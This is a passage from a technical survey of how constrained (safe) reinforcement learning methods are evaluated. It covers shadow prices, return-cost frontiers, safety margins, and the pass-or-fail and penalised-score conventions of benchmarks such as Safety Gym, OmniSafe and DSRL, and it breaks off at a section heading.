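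The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains how to build that policy. In each state, the policy picks each action as often as the mixture would pick it there. Suppose the coin is fair and the cautious policy reaches a junction three times as often as the bold one. At that junction, the combined policy follows the cautious one with probability 3/4. The post credits much of this theory to a book by Eitan Altman.

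The post also has a two-state example of what happens without randomisation. In terms of cost, the agent's only choice that matters is whether to stay put, for a return and cost of 0, or move, for a return and cost of 1. An agent that moves with probability d has a return and cost of d, so the frontier is a straight line from 0 to 1. An agent that can't randomise has to stay put whenever the budget is below 1, so at a budget of 0.99 its return is 0, compared with 0.99 for the agent that randomises.

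An optimal policy needs very little randomness. The operations research paper *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. With a single budget, the agent needs to randomise in only one state, between two actions. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that, in a class of problems with continuous states and actions, the frontier is concave even for deterministic policies.

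Shwartz and Altman (1991) used a linear program to study how the optimal value of a constrained problem changes with its parameters. With finitely many states and actions, the frontier is the value of such a program as a function of the budget, and it consists of straight segments like those in the table.

### The shadow price

The shadow price λ* is the slope of the frontier at the budget. In the table, it is 0.3 at a budget of 25 and zero at 45, where the budget doesn't bind. The term comes from optimisation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines it as the value of one more unit of the constrained resource. That resource need not be safety. In *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph has budgets for steps, tokens and the size of the graph it consults. The shadow price of tokens is the accuracy that one more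 token would add.

The symbol λ also stands for the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, and in theory the two coincide. For a given λ, consider the penalised score

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

A feasible policy's penalised score is at least its return, because its cost is no higher than d. The highest penalised score over all policies is therefore at least V(d) for every λ. Paternain and colleagues prove that it equals V(d) at the best choice of λ, which is the "zero duality gap" in their title. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy with a cost strictly below the budget. Such a policy exists when the Slater constant ζ is positive.

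The result leads to an inequality that holds at every level of cost. At λ*, no policy has a penalised score above V(d), so every policy satisfies

J_R(π) ≤ V(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d).

If its cost is at most c, the right-hand side is at most V(d) + λ*(c − d). That is true of the best policy with a cost of at most c as well, so

V(c) ≤ V(d) + λ*(c − d).

On a graph, the right-hand side is a straight line that touches the frontier at d. The frontier is concave, so it lies on or below this line. At a corner, such as 20 in the table, λ* can be any slope between those of the two neighbouring segments.

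For a policy that violates its budget by v, the inequality becomes

J_R(π) − λ*v ≤ V(d).

If λ* is deducted from return for each unit of excess cost, no violating policy scores higher than the best feasible policy, which returns 21.5 in the example. B returned 22 with a violation of 2, which comes to 21.4 after the deduction. The policy that ignores the budget returns 24 at a cost of 40, which comes to 19.5. A score that subtracts a weighted violation can favor a violating policy if the weight is below λ*. At 0.2 per unit, for example, a policy that returns 23 at a cost of 30 would come to 22.

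The inequality compares a violating policy with the best feasible policy, which is usually unknown, rather than with a feasible method from the results table. B's 21.4 is still above A's return of 20. On this frontier, the 3 extra units of cost that B used are worth 0.9 in return, less than half of its lead of 2 over A. The shadow price is well below the break-even rate of 2/3 between them.

The inequality is also one-sided. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel's lecture slides, *Convex Optimization*, explain that loosening the constraint can't help much if the multiplier is small, and that tightening it must do considerable damage if the multiplier is large. But a large multiplier doesn't guarantee that loosening will help much, nor does a small one guarantee that tightening will do little damage, because the slope may change away from the budget. In the invented example, where the multiplier is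 0.3 per unit, loosening the budget from 25 to 50 could add up to 7.5 to the return, but it adds only 2.5.

Knowing the right multiplier isn't always enough to fix the cost of the trained policy. When the penalty equals the slope of a straight stretch of the frontier, all the policies on that stretch tie, as B, C and their mixture did, so the agent can end up at any cost along it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) nevertheless concludes from the zero duality gap that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers.

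### What a safety margin costs in return

With a safety margin of m, the training budget is d − m. Putting c = d − m into the inequality gives

V(d − m) ≤ V(d) − λ*m.

At the optimum, a margin of m therefore reduces return by at least λ*m. In the invented example, a margin of 5 at a budget of 25 reduces return by 1.5, which is exactly 5 × 0.3 because the frontier is straight from 20 to 25. A margin of 20 reduces return by 9, well above the minimum of 6, because the frontier steepens as the budget approaches the cost of the safest policy.

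Applying the same inequality at the tighter budget gives an upper limit on the return lost to the margin. If λ′ is the shadow price at d − m, the loss is at most λ′m. A margin of 10 lowers the invented budget from 25 to 15, where the shadow price is 0.35, so the loss must be between 3 and 3.5. The actual loss is 3.25.

These limits apply to the best possible policies. A trained agent usually lies below the frontier, and training on a tighter budget may lower its return by more than λ′m if the stronger penalty also stops it from learning the task. If the agent was incurring cost that gained it no return, the margin may not lower its return at all. The theory gives designers a reason to check the slope before choosing a margin, since the same 5 units can barely reduce return on one task and reduce it substantially on another.

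### Measured frontiers on eight tasks

Researchers can't calculate the frontier of a simulated robot task exactly, so they have to estimate it from trained agents. Paternain and colleagues show that varying the penalty weight traces the same set of best trade-offs as varying the budget. One way to estimate the frontier is therefore to train many agents, each with a different fixed penalty weight, and plot their returns against their costs.

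Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a large scale, using eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks, a small robot on a plane has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a simulated walking or hopping body earns reward for moving forward quickly and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit.

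For each task, the study trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. It ran each setting 10 times, changing only the random seed. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and return and cost were averaged over the last 5 percent of those steps. The study also compared three ways of setting the multiplier at two budgets per task: the best of the 25 fixed values for that budget, the ordinary gradient update, and PID control. All 2,480 runs together would take a 16-core processor about 148 days.

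The frontiers have three shapes. On PointCircle1, the curve rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and is nearly flat after that. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant throughout. On HopperVelocity, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300. Spoor and colleagues call a budget restrictive where the curve is steep, because tightening it there reduces return a lot. They add that a restrictive budget isn't necessarily hard to learn.

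The slopes are also hard to compare across tasks because they depend on the scale of the returns. Returns are in the thousands on the speed-limit tasks and in the tens on the navigation tasks, and Spoor and colleagues attribute the generally steeper curves on the speed-limit tasks to this difference.

They tested budgets of 10 and 25 on the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 on the speed-limit tasks. The table shows the method with the highest average return among those whose average cost met the budget. The last column lists the budgets that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future benchmarks.

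| Task | Best at the lower budget | Best at the higher budget | Recommended budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | fixed | PID | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | gradient | none met it | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | gradient | PID | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | gradient | PID | 10, 50 |
| HopperVelocity | gradient | PID | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2dVelocity | gradient | gradient | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | PID | fixed | 5, 400 |
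| AntVelocity | PID | gradient | 5, 400 |

Only Walker2dVelocity has the same winner at both budgets. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update method is consistently best and that testing at a single budget can't show how good an algorithm is. They chose the recommended budgets so that each task has at least one on a steep part of its curve and one on a flatter part.

Some changes of winner may be due to chance. At a budget of 400 on HopperVelocity, PID returned 1,713 and the gradient update 1,683, with standard deviations across seeds of 160 and 141. Others happened because a method missed its budget. The gradient update won at the lower budget on five tasks. PID's average cost exceeded the budget on all five, but its return was higher on four of them. On PointPush1, with a budget of 10, PID returned 1.98 at a cost of 10.68, while the gradient update returned 0.59 at a cost of 8.88.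 Under a hard limit, the gradient update wins, although PID's return was more than three times as high and its cost was only 0.68 over budget.

### PointGoal1 at a budget of 25

PointGoal1 was the only task where all three methods exceeded a budget, so a hard limit rules out all of them. These are the averages and standard deviations over 10 seeds.

| Multiplier | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 23.80 ± 0.92 | 25.48 ± 1.82 |
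| Gradient update | 22.83 ± 1.85 | 25.52 ± 0.56 |
| PID | 24.73 ± 0.70 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |

PID leads on raw return but has about 5 more units of cost than either rival. The break-even rates, calculated as for A and B, are:

PID against the gradient update: (24.73 − 22.83)/(30.84 − 25.52) ≈ 0.36

PID against the fixed multiplier: (24.73 − 23.80)/(30.84 − 25.48) ≈ 0.17.

PID ranks below the fixed multiplier if a unit of cost offsets more than about 0.17 units of return, and also below the gradient update if it offsets more than about 0.36.

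These rates and the slopes below are calculated from the published averages and don't come from Spoor and colleagues. The same results table gives a rough idea of how much return actually rises per unit of extra cost, because each method also ran with a budget of 10. With that budget, the gradient update returned 6.62 at a cost of 9.06. Between its two budgets, its return rose by 16.21 and its cost by 16.46, a slope of 0.98. PID returned 22.34 at a cost of 27.47 with the same budget of 10, and its slope is 0.71.

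Both slopes are well above the break-even rates. At 0.71 units of return per unit of cost, cutting PID's cost to 25.52 would reduce its return to about 21, nearly 2 below the gradient update's. PID's higher raw return is therefore probably due to its extra cost.

PID's slope is more relevant because it covers costs from 27 to 31, which is most of the range in question. The gradient update's slope is an average over costs from 9 to 26. If its curve is concave, the slope near 25 is lower than that average. But PID's slope is less certain, because it is calculated from a cost difference of 3.37 and the standard deviations at its two ends are about 2.

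The runs at a budget of 10 allow another comparison that needs no estimated slope. PID returned 22.34 and the gradient update returned 6.62, but PID's cost was 27.47, nearly three times its budget. With a budget of 25, the gradient update returned 22.83 at a cost of 25.52, so PID's lead disappears when the gradient update is allowed a similar cost.

On PointGoal1, the standard deviations across individual runs are about as large as the gaps between the methods' returns. The fixed multiplier and the gradient update also exceeded the budget by only about 0.5, and whether that counts as a violation depends on measurement noise and tolerance.

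Spoor and colleagues suggest that practitioners may want to train on stricter limits, since individual runs can break a budget that the average meets. The slope of return against cost gives a rough estimate of how much return this would lose. On PointGoal1, the gradient update's slope is 0.98, so lowering the cost limit by 5 would reduce its return by about 5, more than a fifth of the total. On PointCircle1, PID's return rose from 41.30 at a cost of 4.10 to 46.10 at a cost of 23.37, a slope of 0.25. The same margin would reduce PID's return by about 1.2, or less than 3 percent.

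### How far to trust a measured slope

A curve through trained agents is not the true frontier and need not be concave. HopperVelocity's curve steepens again above a cost of 300, which a true frontier with randomised policies can't do. Perfect optimisation at fixed multipliers couldn't produce such a curve either, because if a policy lies below the straight line between two others, then for any multiplier one of those two has a higher penalised score.

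The dip most likely comes from imperfect training and from averaging over seeds whose results vary widely. The agents may also have optimised a different quantity from the one measured, since they trained with a discount factor of 0.99, while costs of up to 1,000 on the speed-limit tasks must be undiscounted totals.

On AntVelocity, the gradient update's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 when the budget rose from 25 to 400, and the standard deviation rose from 23 to 1,055. A policy that meets a budget of 25 also meets one of 400, so the drop in return must come from training.

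The shadow-price inequality can fail on curves like these. An evaluator who measured HopperVelocity's slope at a cost of 200 would find that extra cost adds little return, and would then underestimate the return gained from a violation that took the cost past 300.

Paternain and colleagues also examine what happens when a policy has to come from a neural network. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε, the value that the multiplier method finds falls short of the true optimum by at most

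(B₀ + λB) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ is the shadow price at a slightly tighter budget. The first term is return lost directly to the approximation. The second is the price of a margin that protects the constraint from the same error, so poor approximation does more damage where the frontier is steep. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times ε multiplied by the term in brackets.

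In one experiment, an agent had to cross one of two bridges on a grid to reach a goal, and the shorter route used an unsafe bridge. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, had a larger duality gap, and the coarsest never learned to reach the goal.

Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use can't represent every policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a robot facing a hazard may need to steer left half the time and right half the time. A network that outputs a single mean, with random variation around it, would steer towards the middle most often.

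A measured slope also depends on the algorithm. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1 with 15 multipliers and 5 seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO, the algorithm behind all their main results, with SAC. The curve changed, and PPO had the better trade-off, so a slope measured with PPO shouldn't be used to adjust the return of a SAC agent. PID's slope on PointGoal1 also depends on its settings, and they tried only one combination of gains, with the derivative term switched off.

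It would be convenient to skip the slopes and read the shadow price from the multiplier itself, but in this study that gives the wrong number. Spoor and colleagues used a rescaling that Stooke and colleagues introduced to make the multiplier easier to tune. It multiplies the cost gradient by

β = (length of the reward gradient)/(length of the cost gradient),

so that reward and cost have equal influence on the policy when λ = 1, whatever their units. The penalty per unit of cost is then λβ instead of λ. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the shadow price would also be ten times as large, but the rescaled λ would stay the same because β would absorb the change.

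On PointGoal1, the fixed multiplier for a budget of 25 was 2.31. Someone who mistook it for a shadow price would deduct more than 12 units of return for PID's extra 5.3 units of cost, but PID's own slope of 0.71 implies a deduction of less than 4.

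## Ranking by pass or fail at the budget

In pass-or-fail ranking, the evaluator rejects every method whose cost exceeds the budget and ranks the others, mainly by return. This does not require a measured slope, which the evaluator would need to adjust a method's return for its extra cost.

### The Safety Gym rules

Ray and colleagues stated a rule of this kind in 2019, when they released Safety Gym. At the time, researchers had no agreed way to compare constrained methods. Achiam and colleagues, for example, had compared learning curves and preferred methods whose costs had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others had counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state during training.

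Ray and colleagues measured the return and cost of each agent, along with its cost rate, which is the total cost of the whole training run divided by the number of steps. They then compared agents as follows:

- Every agent that exceeds the budget is worse than every agent that meets it.
- If two agents meet the budget after equally long training, one dominates the other when it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

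They call these "a few common rules" and don't claim to have invented them. The rules also leave many pairs of agents unranked. In the opening example, B comes last because it exceeded the budget. A has a higher return than C, but C's final cost is half of A's, so C may well have had the lower cost rate, in which case neither dominates the other. The rules never rank two agents that both exceed the budget against each other.

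Comparing algorithms over a whole benchmark also requires a common scale. Safety Gym has 18 tasks with a safety cost: three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo), each with three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two densities of hazards. Ray and colleagues trained an unconstrained PPO agent on every task and used its results as the yardstick:

normalised return = J_R / J_R,PPO

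normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_C,PPO − d).

A normalised violation of 1 means that the agent exceeds the budget by as much as unconstrained PPO does. If PPO has a cost of 125 and the budget is 25, an agent with a cost of 35 scores 10/100 = 0.1. The 10⁻⁶ keeps the denominator positive when PPO meets the budget, but in that case exceeding the budget by one unit would give a score of a million. The cost rate is normalised by dividing it by PPO's.

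Every constrained run had a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps. These are the averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs on each.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

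CPO had more than twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian and more than three times that of PPO-Lagrangian, but it ranks below both because its constraint violation was 59 percent of PPO's. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

### "Within noise of zero"

Taken literally, the first rule also rejects the two Lagrangian methods, since their average violations are above zero. Ray and colleagues require an average violation of "zero (or within noise of zero)", so they accept both methods. They don't say how large a violation can be and still count as noise.

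Some allowance was unavoidable because the formula sets every negative difference to zero before averaging. Suppose a method's training runs end at a cost of 23 or 27 equally often. Its average cost is 25, exactly on budget, but its average violation is 1. Any method that targets the budget and sometimes ends slightly above it will therefore have a positive score, and the score alone doesn't show whether the method tends to exceed the budget or just varies from run to run.

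The missing tolerance made little difference to the main result in 2019. CPO's violation was more than 20 times that of PPO-Lagrangian, so almost any tolerance that let the Lagrangian methods pass would have failed CPO. A missing tolerance matters more when methods finish close together near the budget, as they do in later results.

The first rule leaves out differences that appear in the averages for each robot. On the six Point tasks, CPO had a return of 1.005 and a violation of 0.353, so it matched the return of unconstrained PPO while exceeding the budget by about a third as much. The rules don't rank CPO above PPO because both exceed the budget, although CPO is clearly better. On the six Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021, and it ranks above CPO even though its robot learned essentially nothing. There is little reason to rank CPO higher on those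 tasks, however, because its return was about half of PPO's and it exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO did.

CPO's poor results may not be entirely due to the algorithm. Ray and colleagues attributed them to approximation errors, noted that the results contradicted the original CPO paper, and warned that their hand-tuned settings might not show each algorithm at its best. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blame the software. They list Safety Gym's CPO among several implementations that fell short of their own benchmarks, and say many papers reported poor results because they reused such code. With suitable settings, the versions written by Liu and Guo's team controlled costs better on most tasks.

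### How OmniSafe reports results now

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists results on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, with 10 million training steps and a cost budget of 25. For each algorithm and task, it gives the return and the cost, each with a measure of spread. It has no normalised scores, cost rates or ranking, so readers have to decide what counts as meeting the budget.

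Here are six of the 16 constrained algorithms on CarGoal1, where a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Within 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.04 ± 1.82 | 26.80 ± 5.64 | no |
| CPO | 25.52 ± 2.65 | 43.32 ± 14.35 | no |
| TRPO-EarlyTerminated | 22.09 ± 3.07 | 17.97 ± 1.35 | yes |
| RCPO | 18.71 ± 2.72 | 23.10 ± 12.57 | yes |
| PPO-Sauté | 7.12 ± 5.41 | 21.68 ± 29.11 | yes |
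| P3O | −1.10 ± 6.85 | 50.58 ± 99.24 | no |

Eight of the 16 methods meet the budget, and TRPO-EarlyTerminated has the highest return among them. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 5 higher, but its cost exceeded the budget by 1.8, or 7 percent. It would rank first with a budget of 27. A hard cut-off instead groups it with P3O, which had a negative return at twice the allowed cost, and ranks it below PPO-Sauté, whose return was about a quarter as high. The spread of TRPO-Lagrangian's cost is also three times the amount by which it exceeded the budget, so the result is weak evidence that it exceeds the budget at all.

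Pass rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In these results, CPO meets the budget on all six speed-limit tasks and exceeds it on all eight navigation tasks, so its pass rate would be 100% on a benchmark of only speed-limit tasks and 0% on one of only navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian passes five of the speed-limit tasks and two of the navigation tasks. It exceeds the budget by less than 2 on three of the six navigation tasks it fails, and its cost on PointButton2 was 25.10.

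Raw costs are also useful because the same normalised violation can exceed the budget by very different amounts on different tasks. In OmniSafe's results, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 56 on PointGoal1 and 374 on CarButton1. A violation of 0.018 on Safety Gym's scale would therefore exceed the budget by about 0.6 on PointGoal1 but by 6.3, a quarter of the budget, on CarButton1. An evaluator who dismisses 0.018 as noise is much more lenient on tasks where an unconstrained agent is very unsafe.

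### The DSRL convention

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains only on a fixed set of recorded episodes. Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced DSRL, a benchmark with such recordings for 38 tasks from three simulators: Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. They treat meeting the budget as the primary requirement and earning return as the second.

Their score for cost is the ratio of cost to budget:

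normalised cost = J_C / d.

The full formula adds a small constant to the top and bottom in case the budget is zero. For return, they use

normalised return = (J_R − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return),

where the lowest and highest are the extremes observed for the task. A method is safe if its normalised cost is below 1 (some later papers also accept exactly 1). The results tables print safe methods in bold and unsafe ones in grey, and highlight the safe method with the highest return in blue.

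The ratio is easier to interpret than Safety Gym's violation score, because 1.07 means 7 percent over budget whatever an unconstrained agent would do. But the colours don't show the size of the violation. On CarGoal2, COptiDICE had a return of 0.25 at a normalised cost of 0.91, BEAR-Lag had 0.28 at 1.01, and CPQ had 0.65 at 3.75. The colours highlight COptiDICE as the winner and show BEAR-Lag, at 1 percent over budget, in the same grey as CPQ, at almost four times the budget.

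Liu, Guo and colleagues apply the cut-off less strictly in their commentary than in their tables. Two of the methods they tested are the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which predicts actions from a target return and a target cost, and BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded episodes that met the budget. Over the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CDT averaged a return of 0.54 at a cost of 1.06, and BC-Safe averaged 0.34 at 0.75. BC-Safe therefore ranks higher under the cut-off. In their commentary, however, they praise CDT for generally earning higher rewards while maintaining safety, although it exceeded the limit on 12 of the 21 tasks. An average excess of 6 percent may be acceptable for so much more return, but that is a judgement about how much violation to tolerate, and a hard cut-off is supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

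### How averaging over budgets hides a violation

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested how well each algorithm adapts to different limits by training every method with three budgets per task: 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 on the other two simulators. They averaged the three normalised costs and compared the average with 1. A method that exceeds a tight budget can therefore still pass if its cost is far enough below a looser one.

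Here are two invented agents, D and E. Each cell gives the agent's cost, followed by its ratio to the budget.

| Agent | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 | Average ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15 (1.5) | 15 (0.75) | 15 (0.375) | 0.875 | safe |
| E | 14 (1.4) | 18 (0.9) | 36 (0.9) | 1.067 | unsafe |

D ignores the budget. It exceeds the tightest budget by half but still passes, because it leaves so much of the loosest one unused. E also exceeds only the tightest budget, and by less than D, but it fails because it makes better use of the other two, as a designer would want. An agent whose cost is always the same passes at these budgets if that cost is at most about 17, which is 71 percent over the tightest budget.

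The published results contain real cases. BC-All imitates every recorded episode, safe or not, and takes no account of the budget. Its expected cost must therefore be the same at all three budgets, which makes it possible to work backwards from the average. On PointGoal1, its normalised cost was 0.95. If x is its cost, then

(x/20 + x/40 + x/80)/3 = 0.95,

which gives x ≈ 32.6. The convention counts BC-All as safe on this task, although its cost is 63 percent over the budget of 20.

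The same calculation works for all six of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks on which BC-All counts as safe. On three of these (PointGoal1, PointPush2 and CarPush2), its cost is more than 50 percent over the tightest budget, and on PointPush1 it is about 5 percent over. BC-All met all three budgets only on the remaining two. Chance variation between evaluations could shift these figures slightly but is unlikely to explain an excess of half the budget.

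For methods that do respond to the budget, readers can't recover the separate costs from the average. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, B2R, satisfies the constraint on 35 of DSRL's 38 tasks. It also averages over three budgets, so the count means that B2R's average ratio was below 1 on 35 tasks, but doesn't establish that B2R met every budget on any of them. On PointButton1, where B2R's average was 0.96, it could have met all three budgets by a small margin or far exceeded the tightest one.

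An evaluator can avoid the fault by comparing each ratio with 1 before combining anything. D and E would then both pass at two of the three budgets.

### Different budgets on the same benchmark

Papers that use DSRL can still test methods at different budgets. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, state that they follow DSRL's standard evaluation protocol. But they use a single budget per task, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. Each is half the corresponding tightest budget in the original benchmark.

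As a result, the same method can pass in one paper and fail in another. CDT's normalised cost on CarCircle is 0.95 in DSRL's results, which counts as safe, and 2.19 in those of Keswani and colleagues, which is more than double the limit. At their budget of 5, a ratio of 2.19 is a cost of about 11. Averaged over DSRL's budgets of 10, 20 and 40, that cost would give a ratio of 0.64, so the same policy could fail in one paper and pass in the other. Of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, CDT passes five in DSRL's results and two in the newer ones.

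The budgets may not account for all of this, because the training runs may differ too. On BallRun, CDT's ratio fell from 1.16 in DSRL's results to 0.45 under the much tighter budget, although tightening a budget would normally raise the ratio.

The choice of budget affects the ranking of methods as well as their pass rates. On CarGoal1, BCQ-Lag had a normalised cost of 0.78 in the original results and was one of the safe methods. Under a budget of 10, its normalised cost was 2.76, and only two methods passed: FISOR, an earlier method for avoiding violations at every step, and FOCAL, which Keswani and colleagues propose. Both are designed to avoid unsafe states, so a very small budget suits them. The result is useful to someone who needs a cost below 10, but it is little help in choosing the best method for a budget of 80.

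Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, also test on DSRL, using a method they say generalises to any budget. They constrain discounted cost, whereas DSRL scores the undiscounted total. Calling a method "safe on DSRL" is therefore incomplete without specifying the budgets, the kind of cost and how the evaluator combined the results.

### Arguments for a hard cut-off

The main argument for the cut-off is that an evaluator has no reason to reward lowering the cost below the budget if doing so makes the system no safer. Su and colleagues make the related point that cost determines whether a policy is feasible, while reward ranks the feasible policies. They regard the budget as rigid and the return as a flexible target, so treating the two as interchangeable misrepresents the problem.

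The cut-off also removes the incentive to exceed the budget. If return alone determined the ranking, unconstrained TRPO would have come first in the 2019 results, with a larger violation than PPO. A developer could move up such a ranking by loosening the constraint until the agent got a higher return. Under a hard cut-off, extra return can't make up for exceeding the budget, so the developer has to find a better policy within it.

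A practical advantage of ranking by pass or fail is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much return a unit of cost is worth. Two people who disagree about how bad a collision is can still agree that a cost of 43 exceeds a budget of 25.

### Arguments against it

The saturation argument works only if the budget is the point at which extra safety stops having value, which benchmark budgets usually can't be. DSRL uses budgets of 20, 40 and 80 for the same task, and at most one of these can be that point. If it is 20, a method with a cost of 75 does real harm but still passes at the budget of 80. A method with a cost of 21 fails at the budget of 20, even though it does no harm if the point is 80.

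Ray and colleagues don't apply the argument consistently either. They count all costs during training, including those below the limit, because equal costs typically mean equal risk. If that is true during training, it is hard to see why a final cost of 12 should be no safer than one of 24. They may see the limit as the risk a designer has decided to accept after training, but then the limit is a matter of preference, and the claim that lower cost has no further value is too strong.

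Slack can also protect against mistakes. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified MetaDrive task, in which the agent earns reward for speed but incurs a penalty above 10. An agent that learned only from drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. B2R, which also learned from slower drives, stayed below it. They conclude that driving at the limit is riskier than driving with a margin, but a pass-or-fail ranking counts both simply as passes.

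The ranking also doesn't show whether a cautious method could get a higher return by using more of its budget. On PointGoal1 in DSRL's results, BCQ-Lag had a return of 0.71 at a normalised cost of 0.98, and CPQ had 0.57 at 0.35. BCQ-Lag ranks higher, which is correct for someone choosing between these two policies who sees no benefit in staying further below the limit. But CPQ left about two thirds of its budget unused on average, and it might have achieved a higher return with a less cautious policy.

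For research, the most serious objection to a hard cut-off is that it gives no credit for partial progress. A developer who reduces an algorithm's excess over the budget from 100 percent to 7 percent has solved most of the problem, but the algorithm stays in the bottom class until the last 7 percent is gone. The final small reduction that brings it within the budget then moves it above every method that failed and every safe method with a lower return. Because the ranking changes so much at the budget, the rule also rewards developers for choosing a budget that their method happens to meet.

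OmniSafe reports the measured cost for each task, so readers can see how large each violation was. DSRL's tables give only the ratio of cost to budget, averaged over three budgets. A paper that reports only a count of tasks passed or a list of winners omits even that ratio. The count may be the right summary for an operator with a fixed legal or physical limit, if it was computed at that limit. An evaluator comparing algorithms should report the size of each violation alongside the pass or fail result, because a 1 percent excess and a 275 percent excess support very different conclusions.

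## Scores that combine return and violation

Unlike a pass-or-fail ranking, a combined score gives a developer credit for reducing a violation, because it lowers a method's return according to the size of the violation. The simplest one is the penalised return,

S = J_R − β·max(0, J_C − d),

where the evaluator picks β, the amount of return deducted for each unit of violation. The score of a feasible policy is just its return.

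In OmniSafe's results on CarGoal1, for example, setting β = 1 lowers TRPO-Lagrangian's score only from 27.0 to 25.2, which is still higher than the 22.1 of TRPO-EarlyTerminated, the best method within the budget. CPO exceeded the budget by much more, and its score drops from 25.5 to 7.2.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the evaluator has to choose β, and a bad choice can let violations raise the score. For any combined score, the evaluator should check whether violations can raise it, whether it favours methods that leave budget unused, and whether its ranking changes with the units or with the other methods in the comparison.

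### How large β has to be

The shadow-price inequality implies that no violating policy can score higher than the best feasible one if β is at least λ*. If β is smaller than the slope of the frontier just above the budget, some violating policy scores higher.

When β equals λ*, a policy that breaks the budget can tie with the best feasible policy. On the invented frontier, where the slope at a budget of 25 is 0.3, the best policy with a cost of 30 scores 23 − 0.3 × 5 = 21.5 at β = 0.3, the same as the best feasible policy. Published versions of this result differ on whether β = λ* is large enough. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the P3O algorithm, states that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions when the penalty is at least as large as the largest multiplier. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*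 (2025) requires a penalty strictly larger than the multiplier. The tie favours the stricter version, since a policy that breaks the budget also maximises the score at β = 0.3.

The theorem in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* also assumes that return is concave and cost is convex in the variables being optimised. This holds for a policy's occupation measure, because return and cost are both linear in it, but generally fails for the parameters of a neural network. For trained agents, the condition on β can therefore serve as a guide, but it doesn't guarantee the theorem's result.

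Evaluators usually don't know λ*, but they can sometimes tell that β is too small. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) proves that if the policy with the highest penalised score violates the constraint, its score is at least the best feasible return. So if the best feasible return is known and a violating policy's penalised score exceeds it, β is too small.

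The condition on β guarantees the top score only for the best feasible policy, which is rarely in the results table. In the opening example, B scores 22 − 2β and A scores 20, so B leads until β reaches 1, more than three times the shadow price. Ranking B higher can be reasonable when a researcher is comparing optimisers, because B's return is only 0.1 below the best possible at its cost, while A's is 1.2 below.

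A very large β turns the score back into a pass-or-fail test, except that it still ranks the failing methods, mostly by the size of their violations. At β = 1,000, exceeding the budget by only 0.01 would lower TRPO-Lagrangian's score on CarGoal1 by 10 units of return, enough to put it behind TRPO-EarlyTerminated. A large β also magnifies noise. The method from the earlier example whose runs end at a cost of 23 or 27 has an average violation of 1, so it would lose β units of return.

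The penalised return does well on two of the other checks. It gives no credit for slack, and adding or removing a method never changes the order of the rest. But it depends on units, because β has to grow with the scale of the rewards, and the right β varies between tasks along with the shadow price. Evaluators who want one score for a whole benchmark therefore tend to normalise first.

### Three winners from the same Safety Gym results

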